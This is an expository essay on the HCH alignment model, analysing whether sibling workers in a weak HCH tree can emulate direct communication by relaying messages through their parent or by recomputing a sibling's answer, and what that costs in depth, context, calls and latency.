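# Can siblings in an HCH tree communicate through their parents?

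## HCH trees and the missing link between siblings

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a theoretical model of how a person could answer hard questions by consulting copies of themselves. The person can ask the copies sub-questions, and each copy can ask sub-questions of further copies. The model comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Nobody can copy a human a billion times, but a trained system might approximate the answers the copies would have given, so alignment researchers use HCH mostly as a target.

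The copies form a tree. In the basic version of the model, messages run only between a copy who asks and a copy who answers, so siblings, who answer to the same parent, can't talk to each other directly. The question is whether they can get the same effect by going through their parent, and how much extra work that takes.

### The definition

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted online in January 2016) begins with a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he could consult that same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this his best way to state precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" on a question would be, though he added that it had plenty of problems.

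One problem is that the definition refers to itself. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, asked how the recursion could end, since if the real Hugh just hands his question to the machine, then so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Vaniver, another commenter, replied that only some strategies fail this way. Hugh can answer what he can himself and split up only what is too hard. Christiano conceded that the definition does not single out one answer when the questions never get down to something answerable.

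A limit on the number of levels removes that difficulty. Write H(q, M) for what the person answers to question q with M to consult. Then:

- HCH₀(q) = H(q, nobody)
- HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁)

At level zero the person works alone. At level one the person can consult people who work alone, and so on upwards.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example. Suppose a worker (one copy in the tree, human or model) receives this question and, as the parent, gives 300 × 5019 to one child and 51 × 5019 to another. The children return 1,505,700 and 255,969, and the parent adds them to get 1,761,669. Each worker in Ought's scheme sees a page with its question, the sub-questions it has asked so far and their answers. The two children are siblings, but neither sees anything to show that the other exists.

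This is weak HCH, in which a child receives one question, returns one answer and cannot be consulted again. In strong HCH, a parent can consult the same child repeatedly, and messages can contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for a text or a worker. Writers have used the name "HCH" for both. The 2016 post defines the weak form, but Christiano later used the name for the strong form, while many of his readers still used it for the weak one. A claim about what HCH can do is therefore hard to assess without knowing which form its author meant.

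### Why siblings cannot hear each other

In weak HCH, the isolation of siblings follows from the definition, because HCHₙ₋₁ takes only the text of a question as input. Suppose a parent sends one question to child A and another to child B. B's answer depends only on the text of B's question, what sort of worker B is, and the answers to any questions B asks, which depend in turn on what B wrote. Only the parent writes questions for B, so A's findings can affect B's answer only if the parent includes them in a question to B.

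Ought points out that without direct links between siblings, each worker can have a simple goal, which is to return whatever most helps the worker who asked. If a worker could affect distant parts of the tree without going through its parent, its goal would be less clear. For example, a worker who could message its sibling directly would have to help both its sibling and its parent, who may want different things.

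Isolation does no harm in the multiplication, because the two partial products are independent until the parent adds them. In many other tasks, the subtasks depend on each other, and programming has many examples.

Suppose a parent has to produce a small appointments program. It asks worker A to write the code that saves appointments to a file and worker B to write the code that reads them back. It tells both workers that each line of the file holds one appointment, with the date and time first and then a title. A realises that a time without a time zone is ambiguous, because somebody may enter an appointment in Berlin and open the program in London. So A's code saves "2026-03-03 09:00 +01:00" instead of "2026-03-03 09:00". B doesn't know about the change and writes a reader for the original format. When the parent combines the two parts, the reader may stop with an error at the first line.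 Or it may treat "+01:00" as the start of the title and show the user in London a nine o'clock appointment that is really at eight, which is worse because nobody gets a warning.

If A could have contacted B directly, A would have sent one sentence and B would have changed a few lines of code. Instead, both workers did sensible work on the questions they had, and their answers clash. Ought describes the general danger similarly, as a failure that goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole problem, even though every worker does its best with what it can see and no single step looks like a mistake. A careful parent may well notice the clash when the two answers arrive, but by then B has finished, and in weak HCH the parent cannot go back to B.

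A file format is an interface, a place where two pieces of work have to fit together, and interfaces are the clearest case for a link between siblings. But siblings can also clash over something no one thought of as an interface. If a parent asks two children for a distance each without naming a unit, one child may answer in miles and the other in kilometres. Ought describes a related case, in which a worker would like to ask its parent which unit would be most useful. The parent could settle the matter for the siblings too, but they don't strictly need it to. Either unit will do as long as both use it, and the siblings could agree on one in seconds if they could talk to each other.

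Siblings that can't communicate may also duplicate work. Vaniver imagines that Hugh needs three lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one) to prove a mathematical conjecture. He sends each lemma to a copy of himself, and each copy may ask for further lemmas. Since the copies communicate only up and down, and normally only when a copy starts and when it finishes, the tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. As a partial remedy, Ought mentions storing every answer and reusing it when exactly the same input appears again. If two copies worded the same lemma differently, the tree would presumably still prove it twice.

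### What it means to emulate a conversation

Siblings in weak HCH cannot exchange messages directly, but they might still be able to emulate an exchange. Suppose two trees have the same workers and the same question at the top, but siblings A and B can message each other directly only in the first tree. The second tree emulates the first if their final answers agree in substance. Small differences in wording don't matter, since a human or a language model is unlikely to phrase an answer identically twice.

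This standard applies only to the output at the top of the tree, so the information may travel by another route, and workers may repeat things that the linked workers did once. The standard is still demanding, because even a working program can fail to meet it. Suppose A never thinks of time zones, so both halves of the program leave them out. The halves fit together and the program runs, but if A and B would have noticed the omission by talking, the tree has not emulated their conversation. Emulation also doesn't guarantee quality. If A and B would have talked each other into a bad file format, a faithful emulation gives the parent the same bad format.

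Even if an emulation exists, it may require far too many resources to use. Four kinds of overhead come up often.

**Depth** is the number of levels of delegation below the top worker. The multiplication tree has a depth of one. Some methods of passing information need extra levels, which leaves fewer for the problem itself when the tree has a fixed depth limit.

**Context** is the text that one worker can see at once, measured in tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. A parent's context has to hold its own question, the sub-questions and the answers. If A and B each return 3,000 tokens of code, the parent needs 6,000 tokens of space for the answers alone, before it starts comparing them. Ought wants a fixed limit on what any worker sees, so the answers may not fit.

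**Calls** are the questions anyone asks a worker, including the one asked of the top worker. Ought proposes a budget for calls, in which a parent gives each child part of its own allowance and the child reports back how much it used.

**Latency**, the time until the final answer, is set by the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. In the abstract model, one can assume that children reply at once, which Ought calls the cleanest assumption. Rafael Harth, in another comment under Christiano's post, describes this as freezing time for the person who asks until the whole subtree has finished. Real people can't be frozen, so Ought considers either stopping the clock, which gives the waiting worker extra time to think, or handing the half-finished page to a fresh worker, who lacks any thoughts the first one didn't write down. It prefers the fresh worker, provided that workers can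 leave notes.

### Ten levels of ten

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano how much a tree with ten levels could do if each worker had one day to think and could ask ten sub-questions.

That tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 workers and about three million years of work. Its depth is nine, because the top worker's level does not count. Its latency depends heavily on when the workers ask their questions. In one round of delegation, a parent asks some children at the same time and collects all their answers. Let every worker spread its sub-questions over r rounds, and let Tₙ be the number of days that a tree of n levels takes, with T₁ = 1. If a worker's clock stops while it waits, then Tₙ = 1 + r × Tₙ₋₁.

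| How each worker asks its ten sub-questions | Calls | Days until the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in one round | 1,111,111,111 | 10 |
| Five, then the other five | 1,111,111,111 | 1,023 |
| One at a time | 1,111,111,111 | 1,111,111,111 |

The calls are the same in every row. A parent needs a second round to react to anything its children say, and adding one at each level increases the time from ten days to nearly three years.

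Christiano guessed that a tree of this size is roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", with the condition "at least if we strengthen the model by allowing pointers". He added that it depends on the human, that it is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it, who was less optimistic, objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for workers at the different levels. The thread contains no reply, so the estimate lacks the account of who asks whom for what that readers would need to check it.

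Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a similar doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. His workers also live for one day, starting with arithmetic and getting as far as algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives and that, he thought, no everyday metaphor could explain. He could imagine them doing it by blindly carrying out the steps of a smarter program, but then none of them would understand what the whole system was doing. Christiano accepted that these difficulties were legitimate. He thought the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be broken into parts, expected such systems to manage things that looked to him even harder, and proposed settling the matter with experiments on simple tasks. Neither had a worked example, so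 the exchange shows where they disagreed but gives little evidence of who is right.

Both discussions also concern something stronger than weak HCH. Christiano's estimate assumes pointers, and Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around other workers' phone numbers, which serve as pointers. Weak HCH has no pointers. Two workers at the bottom of the ten-level tree may have no common ancestor except the worker at the top. If one of them learns something the other needs, the information has to be passed from child to parent nine times, then from parent to child nine times. The steps down are awkward because each has to be a new question to a new copy.

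## Relaying by asking again

A message between siblings takes one step up, to the parent they share, and one step down, which is much shorter than the path between two distant workers at the bottom of a tree. In weak HCH the parent can't forward a message directly, but it can ask a new question that includes what it has just learned. A relay is a message that travels through the parent or parents connecting two workers, and asking again is the simplest way to make one.

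### The appointments program, second attempt

Take the appointments program again, in which A finds that a time without a time zone is ambiguous. Each child gets only one call, so let A1 and B1 be the first copies and A2 and B2 their successors. A relay could go like this:

1. The parent asks A1 for the saving code and B1 for the reading code. It tells each of them that somebody else is writing the other half, and that they should stop and report anything the other person needs to know.
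2. A1 notices the ambiguity and returns early, with its unfinished code and a note that every time should end in an offset such as "+01:00".
3. B1, who knows nothing of this, returns a reader for the original format.
4. The parent starts B2 with the original task, B1's code and A1's note.
5. B2 adapts the reader and makes a request of its own. It wants a vertical bar before the title, so that the reader doesn't have to guess where the time ends.
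6. The parent starts A2 with the original task, A1's unfinished code, A1's note and B2's request. A2 agrees to the bar and finishes the code.

The two halves now fit. The relay took four calls and three rounds of delegation, while linked siblings would have needed two calls and one round. If A2 had refused the bar, the parent would have had to start a B3 to deal with the refusal. A parent who expects problems with the format can ask A first and B afterwards, which avoids B1's useless reader but still takes three rounds.

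Without the instruction in the first step, A1 wouldn't know that anyone is writing a reader, and might change the format without saying so. The parent would then have to notice for itself that a detail in A's code matters to B.

A1 also had to end its call to say anything, because a child's only output is its answer. The parent waits for that answer, so a child can't interrupt with urgent news. If A1 returns early, the parent has to make an extra call, but if A1 waits, B1 wastes more effort. Ought's proposed budget for calls makes returning early less wasteful, since the parent gets back whatever A1 didn't use and can give it to A2.

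A worker may also return early without a finding. In a comment under Christiano's post, Vaniver describes Hugh reporting upwards that he didn't know how to make progress on the problem he received. Vaniver also worries about circular dependencies, where one question depends on a second, which depends on a third, which depends on the first, and suggests giving each copy the whole chain of questions that led to its own. Siblings can get stuck in a similar loop. If A2 says that it will use whatever format B prefers, and B3 says that it will use whatever A prefers, the parent could keep relaying these messages until its budget runs out. A fresh worker who sees the record of the exchange can notice the loop and pick a format.

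### Running a conversation in rounds

When A1 leaves unfinished code for A2, it does on a small scale what Ought calls iteration. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes and writes a chain of three workers as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the problem, H is the worker and the number is how many calls remain. The innermost worker goes first and starts from nothing. Its partial answer goes to the next worker, and the outermost one, who sees a zero, has to finish. Workers can leave notes for their successors as long as the notes take no longer to write and read than the available time. The count of remaining calls would help in a relay as well, because a worker who knows that nobody will come after it has a reason to settle the matter instead of asking another question.

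A conversation between siblings amounts to several of these chains side by side, with the parent moving messages between them. This gives a general method. Suppose some linked siblings talk in synchronous rounds, meaning that they all read their messages, all work, and then all send new messages at the same time. What one sibling does in a round has the form

(new notes, outgoing messages) = W(task, old notes, incoming messages)

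where W stands for how the worker behaves. In weak HCH, the parent can put everything inside the brackets on the right into a question to a fresh child and ask for everything on the left as the answer. It does this for each sibling, sorts the outgoing messages by addressee, and starts the next round. Ought uses nearly the same form for a conversation with an outside user, where each new task contains the transcript and the current state and asks for the next message and the next state.

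We can show by induction that the method works. Before the first round there are no notes or messages, so the parent has exactly what the linked siblings have. If this is still true after some number of rounds, then in the next round each fresh child receives the same task, notes and messages as the linked sibling it replaces. Since it is a copy of the same worker, it produces the same notes and messages, so the parent's material matches the siblings' after that round too, and therefore after every round. Real workers vary from one attempt to the next, but the same argument applies to their chances of producing each possible answer.

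The induction assumes that the "old notes" contain everything that would have affected the sibling's behaviour. It therefore fails for unwritten state, which is whatever a worker knows or has in mind but hasn't put into a message or note. Ought accepts the loss of this state when it hands a half-finished page to a fresh worker.

Each child must also have time to take in its notes and messages and still do its work, and the parent must be able to hold all the siblings' notes and messages and copy them exactly. If the siblings have children of their own, those subtrees must finish within the round or leave notes as well. If a conversation doesn't come in rounds, the parent has to split it into them. The parent can imitate A interrupting B mid-sentence only if the rounds are about as short as a sentence, and each round takes one call per sibling.

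The method adds no depth as long as one parent can manage the whole exchange. A1, A2 and all later copies of A are children of the same parent, so each has the same number of levels below it.

### Rereading and waiting

Fresh workers have to read what their predecessors already knew. Suppose two siblings exchange twenty messages of 200 tokens each, and a fresh worker writes each message after reading all the earlier ones. The first worker reads nothing, the second reads 200 tokens and the twentieth reads 3,800, for a total of 200 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 38,000 tokens. Two siblings who remembered the conversation would read each message once, for a total of 4,000 tokens. With fresh workers the total grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, so the gap widens as the conversation gets longer.

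| Messages of 200 tokens | Both siblings remember | Fresh workers read everything | Fresh workers read a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 5,400 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 38,000 | 11,400 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 156,000 | 23,400 |

In the last column, every worker after the first reads the latest message and a 400-token summary. This requires much less reading, but whoever writes the summary doesn't know what later workers will need. Ought mentions a related drawback of pages that workers can overwrite. Unlike a single editor, who remembers the earlier versions of a page, each worker sees only the current one. If A3 deletes the reason for a decision, A4 may reverse the decision.

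For people, rereading also takes up working time. If we assume, for illustration, a reading speed of 240 words a minute and three words to every four tokens, the twentieth worker needs almost 12 minutes to read 3,800 tokens. That leaves about three of Ought's 15 minutes to think and write a reply.

The parent's page can fill up faster than any child's. On the pages Ought describes first, workers can add text but not remove any. If the parent writes the whole conversation so far into each new question, the twenty questions take 38,000 tokens and the twenty answers 4,000, so a 4,000-token conversation fills 42,000 tokens of the parent's page. The parent can avoid most of this if its page is editable, and pointers would let it hand over the transcript without copying it.

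Another of Ought's proposals reduces the rework by keeping every worker's page after the worker has answered. If the parent changes a question, the system marks the child's page as stale, and somebody later revises it. B's page would keep most of its reader, and a new worker would change only the lines that deal with times. This goes beyond weak HCH, and it needs an algorithm to choose which stale page to revise next, because no worker sees more than one page.

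If the parent's context fills up before the siblings finish, someone has to take over from the parent. The parent can write notes on the whole exchange, give them to one child, and ask that child to run the rest of the conversation. That child and the successors of A and B then sit one level lower than the parent and siblings they replace. If a parent can manage twenty rounds and the conversation needs sixty, this happens twice and uses two levels of depth that A and B would otherwise have for their own subproblems. Alternatively, the parent can return early and let its own parent start a replacement, which uses no extra depth but adds rounds and reading one level up. Ought's method of having a fresh worker take over a half-finished page also uses no extra depth, but it depends on machinery outside the tree to make the switch.

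Relaying is also slow, because the parent can't start a new round until the slowest child has returned. Suppose ten siblings work for ten rounds, and in each round a different one takes five hours while the other nine take one hour. Every sibling then works 14 hours, but the conversation lasts 50 hours. With direct links, two quick siblings who needed nothing from the slow one could have kept talking.

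The waiting time multiplies with each level of the tree. With r rounds at each level, a tree of n levels takes Tₙ = 1 + r × Tₙ₋₁ steps. Four levels take four steps if every worker asks all its questions in one round. Suppose instead that each worker above the bottom level runs a twenty-message conversation between its children, and that the messages alternate, so each needs its own round. The answer then takes 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 steps. At 15 minutes a step, the wait grows from one hour to about 88 days.

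### Messages from further away

Siblings have only their parent between them, so a message from one to the other takes two hops, where a hop is one step between a parent and a child. In a tree where every worker above the bottom has ten children, the third level below the top has 1,000 workers. If two of them are picked at random, the chance that they are siblings is 9 in 999. The chance that they share a grandparent but not a parent is 90 in 999, and a message between them then takes four hops. In the other 900 cases, they are connected only through the top worker, and the message takes six hops. The average for a random pair is 5.8 hops.

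A six-hop relay interrupts many workers besides the sender and the receiver. The sender has to return early to its parent, who returns early to the grandparent, who returns early to the top worker. The top worker waits until everyone it asked in that round has returned, including the branch that contains the receiver. Then it starts a fresh child, who starts another, who starts a fresh copy of the receiver. To avoid losing work, the returning workers must also report the state of everything beneath them. With 500 tokens of notes for each bottom worker, a worker one level up returns 5,000 tokens and a worker two levels up returns 50,000, even if the message is only one sentence. They can report less, but then their successors have to redo some of the work.

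The sentence may not arrive intact. Six hops pass through five intermediaries, and each of them has to shorten something. A's grandparent might report that "the file format is settled" and leave out the offset because it seems unimportant at that level. If each intermediary keeps a needed detail with probability 0.95, the detail gets through all five 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. If the receiver needs ten such details and they get lost independently, all ten arrive only 8% of the time. The 0.95 is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for HCH.

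Patient Safety Solutions' *Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* describes a 2007 study by Bhabra in which junior doctors handed over 12 fictional patients, with 20 facts about each. One group did it purely by word of mouth, and after five handoffs 6 of the 240 facts (2.5%) were left, which corresponds to keeping about 48% at each handoff. Workers in HCH write their messages and can quote, so they should do much better than this group. Still, the study suggests that workers would have to write carefully to reach 0.95, especially when they pass on hundreds of details at once.

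*The Telephone Theorem* (2021), a mathematical result by John Wentworth, concerns very long chains. At each step, the information that the current message carries about the first one can stay the same or shrink, but it can't grow or fall below zero. It must therefore approach a limit, and close to that limit each step preserves almost all the remaining information. In the long run, information disappears unless the intermediaries keep it nearly perfectly at nearly every step. Information survives a step perfectly only if some feature of the message, such as its length, comes through exactly. A commenter on the post found the mathematics close to tautological, since it shows little more than that losses must stop at some point. The theorem doesn't give the percentage of information that survives five intermediaries, but it supports copying the line "2026-03-03 09:00 +01:00" exactly and paraphrasing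 only the text around it.

Wentworth points out that sending many copies is a loophole. In his example, somebody cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error in every cut. No single piece stays reliable, but the average length of all the pieces at a late stage still matches the original about as well as a single cut would.

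A tree has only one path between any two workers, so sending several copies of a message means having several workers do each intermediary's job and comparing what they pass on. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But in HCH their errors are unlikely to be independent, because all five are copies of the same worker. If one of them thinks the offset is too dull to mention, the others probably do too.

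An intermediary can also ask what a message meant. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to Christiano's research plans, considers an assistant who delegates to another assistant, and so on for 100 layers. Zhu agrees that by default the last assistant would have a badly distorted idea of what the person at the start cares about. The FAQ proposes training assistants to be extremely cautious and to check with their overseer whenever they are unsure. In weak HCH, checking means returning early, so each clarification requires its own relay. Checking also helps only with gaps that somebody notices. For example, "The file format is settled" is a clear sentence, so a worker who reads it has no reason to ask about time zones.

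### From one long thinker to an economy

Some ambitious claims about weak HCH assume that siblings can communicate somehow. In the same FAQ, Zhu argues that weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy as large as the United States'. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views, though he would have put many small points differently.

Zhu holds that weak HCH can imitate a single human who thinks for a long time, and concludes that it can also imitate teams of such people, and teams of teams. If a corporation is teams of teams of teams doing mental work, then weak HCH can match the output of any corporation, and even of many corporations that communicate with one another.

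Imitating one long thinker requires no exchange between siblings. A worker makes some progress, writes it down and has another copy continue, as in Ought's iteration. How far this goes depends on how much of the thinking gets into the notes and how well the notes survive. To illustrate how far long reflection can get, Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. On these assumptions, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ = 2 billion years. Zhu's example doesn't cover how one worker hands over to the next, but if the workers took 15-minute turns around the clock, there would be about 70 trillion handovers. Wentworth's theorem does bear on a chain of that length, and only results that the workers copy exactly, or keep in many copies, could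 reach the end.

Zhu later doubted how much reasoning can be put into writing. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* he considered an AI theorem-prover that reasons like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. When Ramanujan heard a puzzle about house numbers, he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and it came to mind. Zhu thought that written, step-by-step reasoning could check such results, but he saw no reason to expect that it could produce them. A commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem-prover functions and then copy its way of reasoning, which might take far more work than the prover itself does. This is less of a concern if the worker is Ramanujan, because every copy then has his gift. But a chain of Ramanujans who each work for 15 minutes could still miss an insight that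 comes only after months of thinking about a problem.

The argument needs relays when it moves from one person to a team. If the members of a team only report to a manager, the manager can be a parent with several long-thinking children, and no relay is needed. But the members of most real teams ask each other questions, object and change their plans, and a collection of separate long thinkers does none of this. The FAQ goes from the person to the team without explaining how messages get from one member to another. The round-by-round method makes this step sound, provided that the members' states fit into notes and the parent can hold them all.

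Zhu claims only that the imitation is possible in principle, so practical problems don't refute him, but they do show how little his claim implies about practice. An economy with 100 million bottom workers and ten children per parent needs eight levels below the top. Two random bottom workers are then 15.8 hops apart on average, and nine out of ten messages between such pairs would have to go through the top worker, whose context is no larger than anyone else's. These messages pass through 15 intermediaries, and if each keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, the detail arrives 46% of the time. If every worker above the bottom ran a twenty-round conversation between its children, at 15 minutes a step, the final answer would take about 770,000 years.

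A second answer in the FAQ seems to conflict with the first. The question is how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu replies that this sounds difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, which he describes as a version whose workers can talk directly and share an external memory. But if weak HCH can imitate any corporation, it can imitate one that trains engineers, keeps records and builds rockets, and direct links and shared memory would only reduce the work involved. The two answers agree if "difficult" means that the task takes a lot of work, but if it means that weak HCH can't accumulate the knowledge at all, the claim about the economy is false.

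## Recomputing what a sibling would say

If workers are exact copies of one another, worker A may be able to find out what its sibling B would say without receiving a message. Suppose the workers are also deterministic, so that B's answer depends only on the text of its question. If A has that text, it can give it to a child of its own, and the child will return the same answer as B.

A's child is one level lower than B, so it has one fewer level beneath it. If B needs all its levels, the child can't reproduce B's work. A can instead do B's work itself, because A's children are on the same level as B's children and give the same answers to the same questions. But A then has to fit two jobs into one worker's time and context.

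In the appointments program, the parent can include the full text of A's question in B's. B asks a child that question, and the child returns A's saving code. B sees that the code writes lines such as "2026-03-03 09:00 +01:00" and writes a reader to match. This takes three calls. Asking A first and then sending its code to B would take two, with about the same wait. But recomputing A's answer lets the parent send both questions at once, without having to notice that the offset matters.

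This works in only one direction. B would also like a vertical bar before the title, but A can't know that without recomputing B. If each sibling recomputes the other's original task, they may still end up mismatched, because A sees a reader for the old format and drops the offset, while B sees the offset and starts to expect it. If each question also tells the worker to recompute the other sibling, A asks what B would do, B asks what A would do, and so on until the tree runs out of levels.

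The parent can break the circle with a rule, such as letting whoever writes the file decide its format. Or the siblings can number their messages, so that what B writes in round three depends only on what both wrote up to round two. A can then do the parent's job itself by running the whole conversation between its own children. B does the same and gets an identical conversation. For twenty rounds with two messages each, the parent would need 40 calls, while A and B need 80 in total, and the copies of A and B are one level lower in the tree.

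### When the copy answers differently

Real workers may answer the same question differently. Suppose a worker who gets A's question notices the time zone problem 60% of the time. Then there is only a 52% chance (0.6² + 0.4²) that the real A and the copy that B consults agree about whether to write an offset. Even if both notice the problem, one may write "+01:00" and the other may convert all the times to London time.

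A relay avoids this weakness because the parent passes on the note that A actually wrote. Recomputation instead gives B a second, independent draw from the answers A could have given.

Copies can also differ because they have different instructions. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents, both running the language model Claude Sonnet 4, write different parts of the same class (a bundle of data and the functions that use it). The agents could not talk, and neither saw the code that sets up the shared data. One was told to store data as lists, the other as dictionaries (collections whose items are looked up by key). When the two agents otherwise had only the functions' names and parameters, their combined code passed 25% of the tests over 51 tasks. A single agent that had neither storage instruction and saw the set-up code passed 56%.

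Neither agent tried to recompute the other. If the first agent had tried, and its child had inherited the instruction about lists, the child would have predicted lists for the other half of the class. B's "question" has to include everything that B sees. Chacón Sartori also ran the two agents with some randomness in their word choice, to expose hidden ambiguities, and the single agent with none, to get a reproducible result. Recomputation needs the setting without randomness, which has no equivalent for humans.

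### When A doesn't know the question

In weak HCH, A normally sees only its own question. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured what happens when coding agents don't know each other's requests. They built 155 pairs of programming tasks in which both requests can be satisfied, but only if the code for one takes account of the other. In 70 pairs, the two pieces of code must share an interface. In one illustration, a function returns a list while the code that calls it expects a dictionary. In the other 85 pairs, the obvious solutions make incompatible changes to the same lines.

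| Claude Opus 4.8 agents | Pairs that share an interface | Pairs with incompatible changes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, each with one request | 57% | 16% |

The agents working separately usually passed the tests for their own request. Telling an agent that another agent existed didn't help significantly. That makes sense, since an agent can't recompute what a peer would do just from knowing that the peer exists. The comparison with a single agent exaggerates what A would gain from knowing B's question, though, because the single agent also wrote both pieces of code and could change either.

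A could try to reconstruct B's question. A is a copy of the parent, so if A knows the parent's question, it can ask a child which sub-questions the child would send out in the parent's place. If workers are deterministic, the question at the top of the tree determines every question below it, so a worker who knows the top question could in principle rebuild the whole tree. But a child asked "Which sub-questions would you ask about this?" receives a different input from the one the parent received, so it may list different sub-questions.

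Ought has a more reliable idea, which it calls reflection. A command lets workers examine the record of the computation, which could include the pages of the workers above them. A worker who wonders which unit its parent would prefer could then have a child look through those pages instead of asking the parent. Ought thinks this can replace communication to some extent, provided that what workers have written matters much more than what they have in mind. Weak HCH has no such command, so the parent has to copy the relevant questions by hand.

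### A computer made of workers who never meet

Siblings can recompute much more than a file format. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, used recomputation to work out how hard a problem weak HCH could solve in theory. In the argument, the workers imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is over one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the next state and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. It eventually gives its answer by entering a state that means "accept" or "reject".

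In Hubinger's first strategy, the workers form a chain. Each worker receives the machine's state and entire tape, carries out one step, and passes the new state and tape to a child. The last worker sees the machine accept or reject, and the workers pass the answer back up the chain. This is the iteration from the earlier sections, with notes that leave nothing out. It can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory at most polynomial in the length of the problem, such as n² or n³ cells for a problem of n symbols. The strategy is limited to PSPACE because the entire tape has to fit into each question.

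A commenter then sketched a way to avoid writing out the tape, and Hubinger, who already had a similar proof for another alignment proposal, published a version for weak HCH on 22 July 2020. It covers EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most exponential in a polynomial of the problem's length. The machine may now fill far more tape than any worker could read. So each question contains the problem and asks about only a tiny part of the machine's history. There are two forms:

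- After step i, what state is the machine in, and which symbol is under its head?
- After step i, which symbol is j cells to the right of the head? (A negative j means to the left.)

These questions stay short because even large numbers take few digits to write. If a machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the number of its last step has only 31 digits.

A worker who gets the first kind of question asks three children about step i − 1. One gives the state and the symbol under the head, and the other two give the symbols on either side. The worker can then use the table of rules to carry out one step. A worker who gets the second kind first asks a child for the state and the symbol under the head after step i − 1, and works out how the head moved. If the head moved one cell to the right, a cell that is now three places to its right was four places to its right before, so the worker asks another child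 for the symbol four places to the right after step i − 1. Questions about step 0 need no children, because every worker knows how the machine starts. The top worker asks about a step so late that the machine must have finished, and returns the machine's answer.

Hubinger's strategy needs two corrections, neither of which affects the conclusion. If the head has just left the cell, the strategy returns the symbol from before the step, when it should return the one the machine has just written. The worker can look up the new symbol in the table of rules without another call. Hubinger also starts the machine on an empty tape, so it has no way to read the problem. But every question contains the problem, so a worker asked about step 0 can copy the right symbol from the question.

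Suppose one sibling is asked about the cell to the left of the head after step 9, and another about the cell to the right. Both need to know how the head moved in step 9. If they could communicate, they could work this out once and share it. Instead, each asks a child the same question about step 8. The children receive identical words, so they give identical answers, and the siblings never contradict each other.

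### What "accesses" means

Hubinger says that weak HCH "accesses" EXP. The definition assumes a person H who can solve any problem in P, the class of problems that take at most a polynomial number of steps, and nothing harder. H consults a model M, which is trained to give the answer that H gives with M's help. A training scheme accesses a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every perfectly trained M answer correctly. This does not mean that weak HCH could solve problems in EXP quickly.

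This is a lower bound on what the scheme can reach, so a better strategy might reach more. It doesn't limit how much time or memory M needs. It implies that H would have reason to trust the answer if M were known to be perfectly trained, but not that H could check it.

Commenters questioned how relevant this is to real systems. One noted that complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve small cases of problems thought to be outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. The same commenter thought that people in HCH wouldn't work by imitating Turing machines, so the proof does little to show why the scheme might help in practice. Another argued that if no physical machine can reach the perfectly trained state for problems this hard, safety arguments that assume that state don't apply to anything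 people could build. Hubinger broadly agreed, but thought this showed a need for guarantees that hold for imperfect models, not that the schemes were bad.

For emulating a conversation the proof still has some value, because it gives an explicit strategy whose costs we can count.

### Counting the calls

Let T(i) be the number of calls needed to answer a question about the machine's state after step i, including the call that asks it. Let S(i) be the number for a question about another cell. Then

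T(i) = 1 + T(i − 1) + 2S(i − 1)

S(i) = 1 + T(i − 1) + S(i − 1)

with T(0) = S(0) = 1. This gives T(1) = 4, T(2) = 11, T(3) = 28 and, after ten steps, T(10) = 13,859. Each further step multiplies the number by about 2.4.

For the strategy as Hubinger wrote it, this total is a minimum. If the head has just left the cell in question, the worker asks about the machine's state a second time, which takes at least as many calls as asking about a cell. The repair above removes that second call, so the total can be lower, though it still grows exponentially. With the repair, ten steps take 7,214 calls if the head moves right at every step.

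Nearly all these calls repeat earlier ones. Working back from step 10, a worker needs at most the cells within one place of the head after step 9, within two places after step 8, and so on, up to ten places at the start. There are therefore at most 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 21 = 121 different questions.

| Steps of the machine | Calls without storage | Different questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
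| 5 | 168 | 36 |
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 93,222,357 | 441 |

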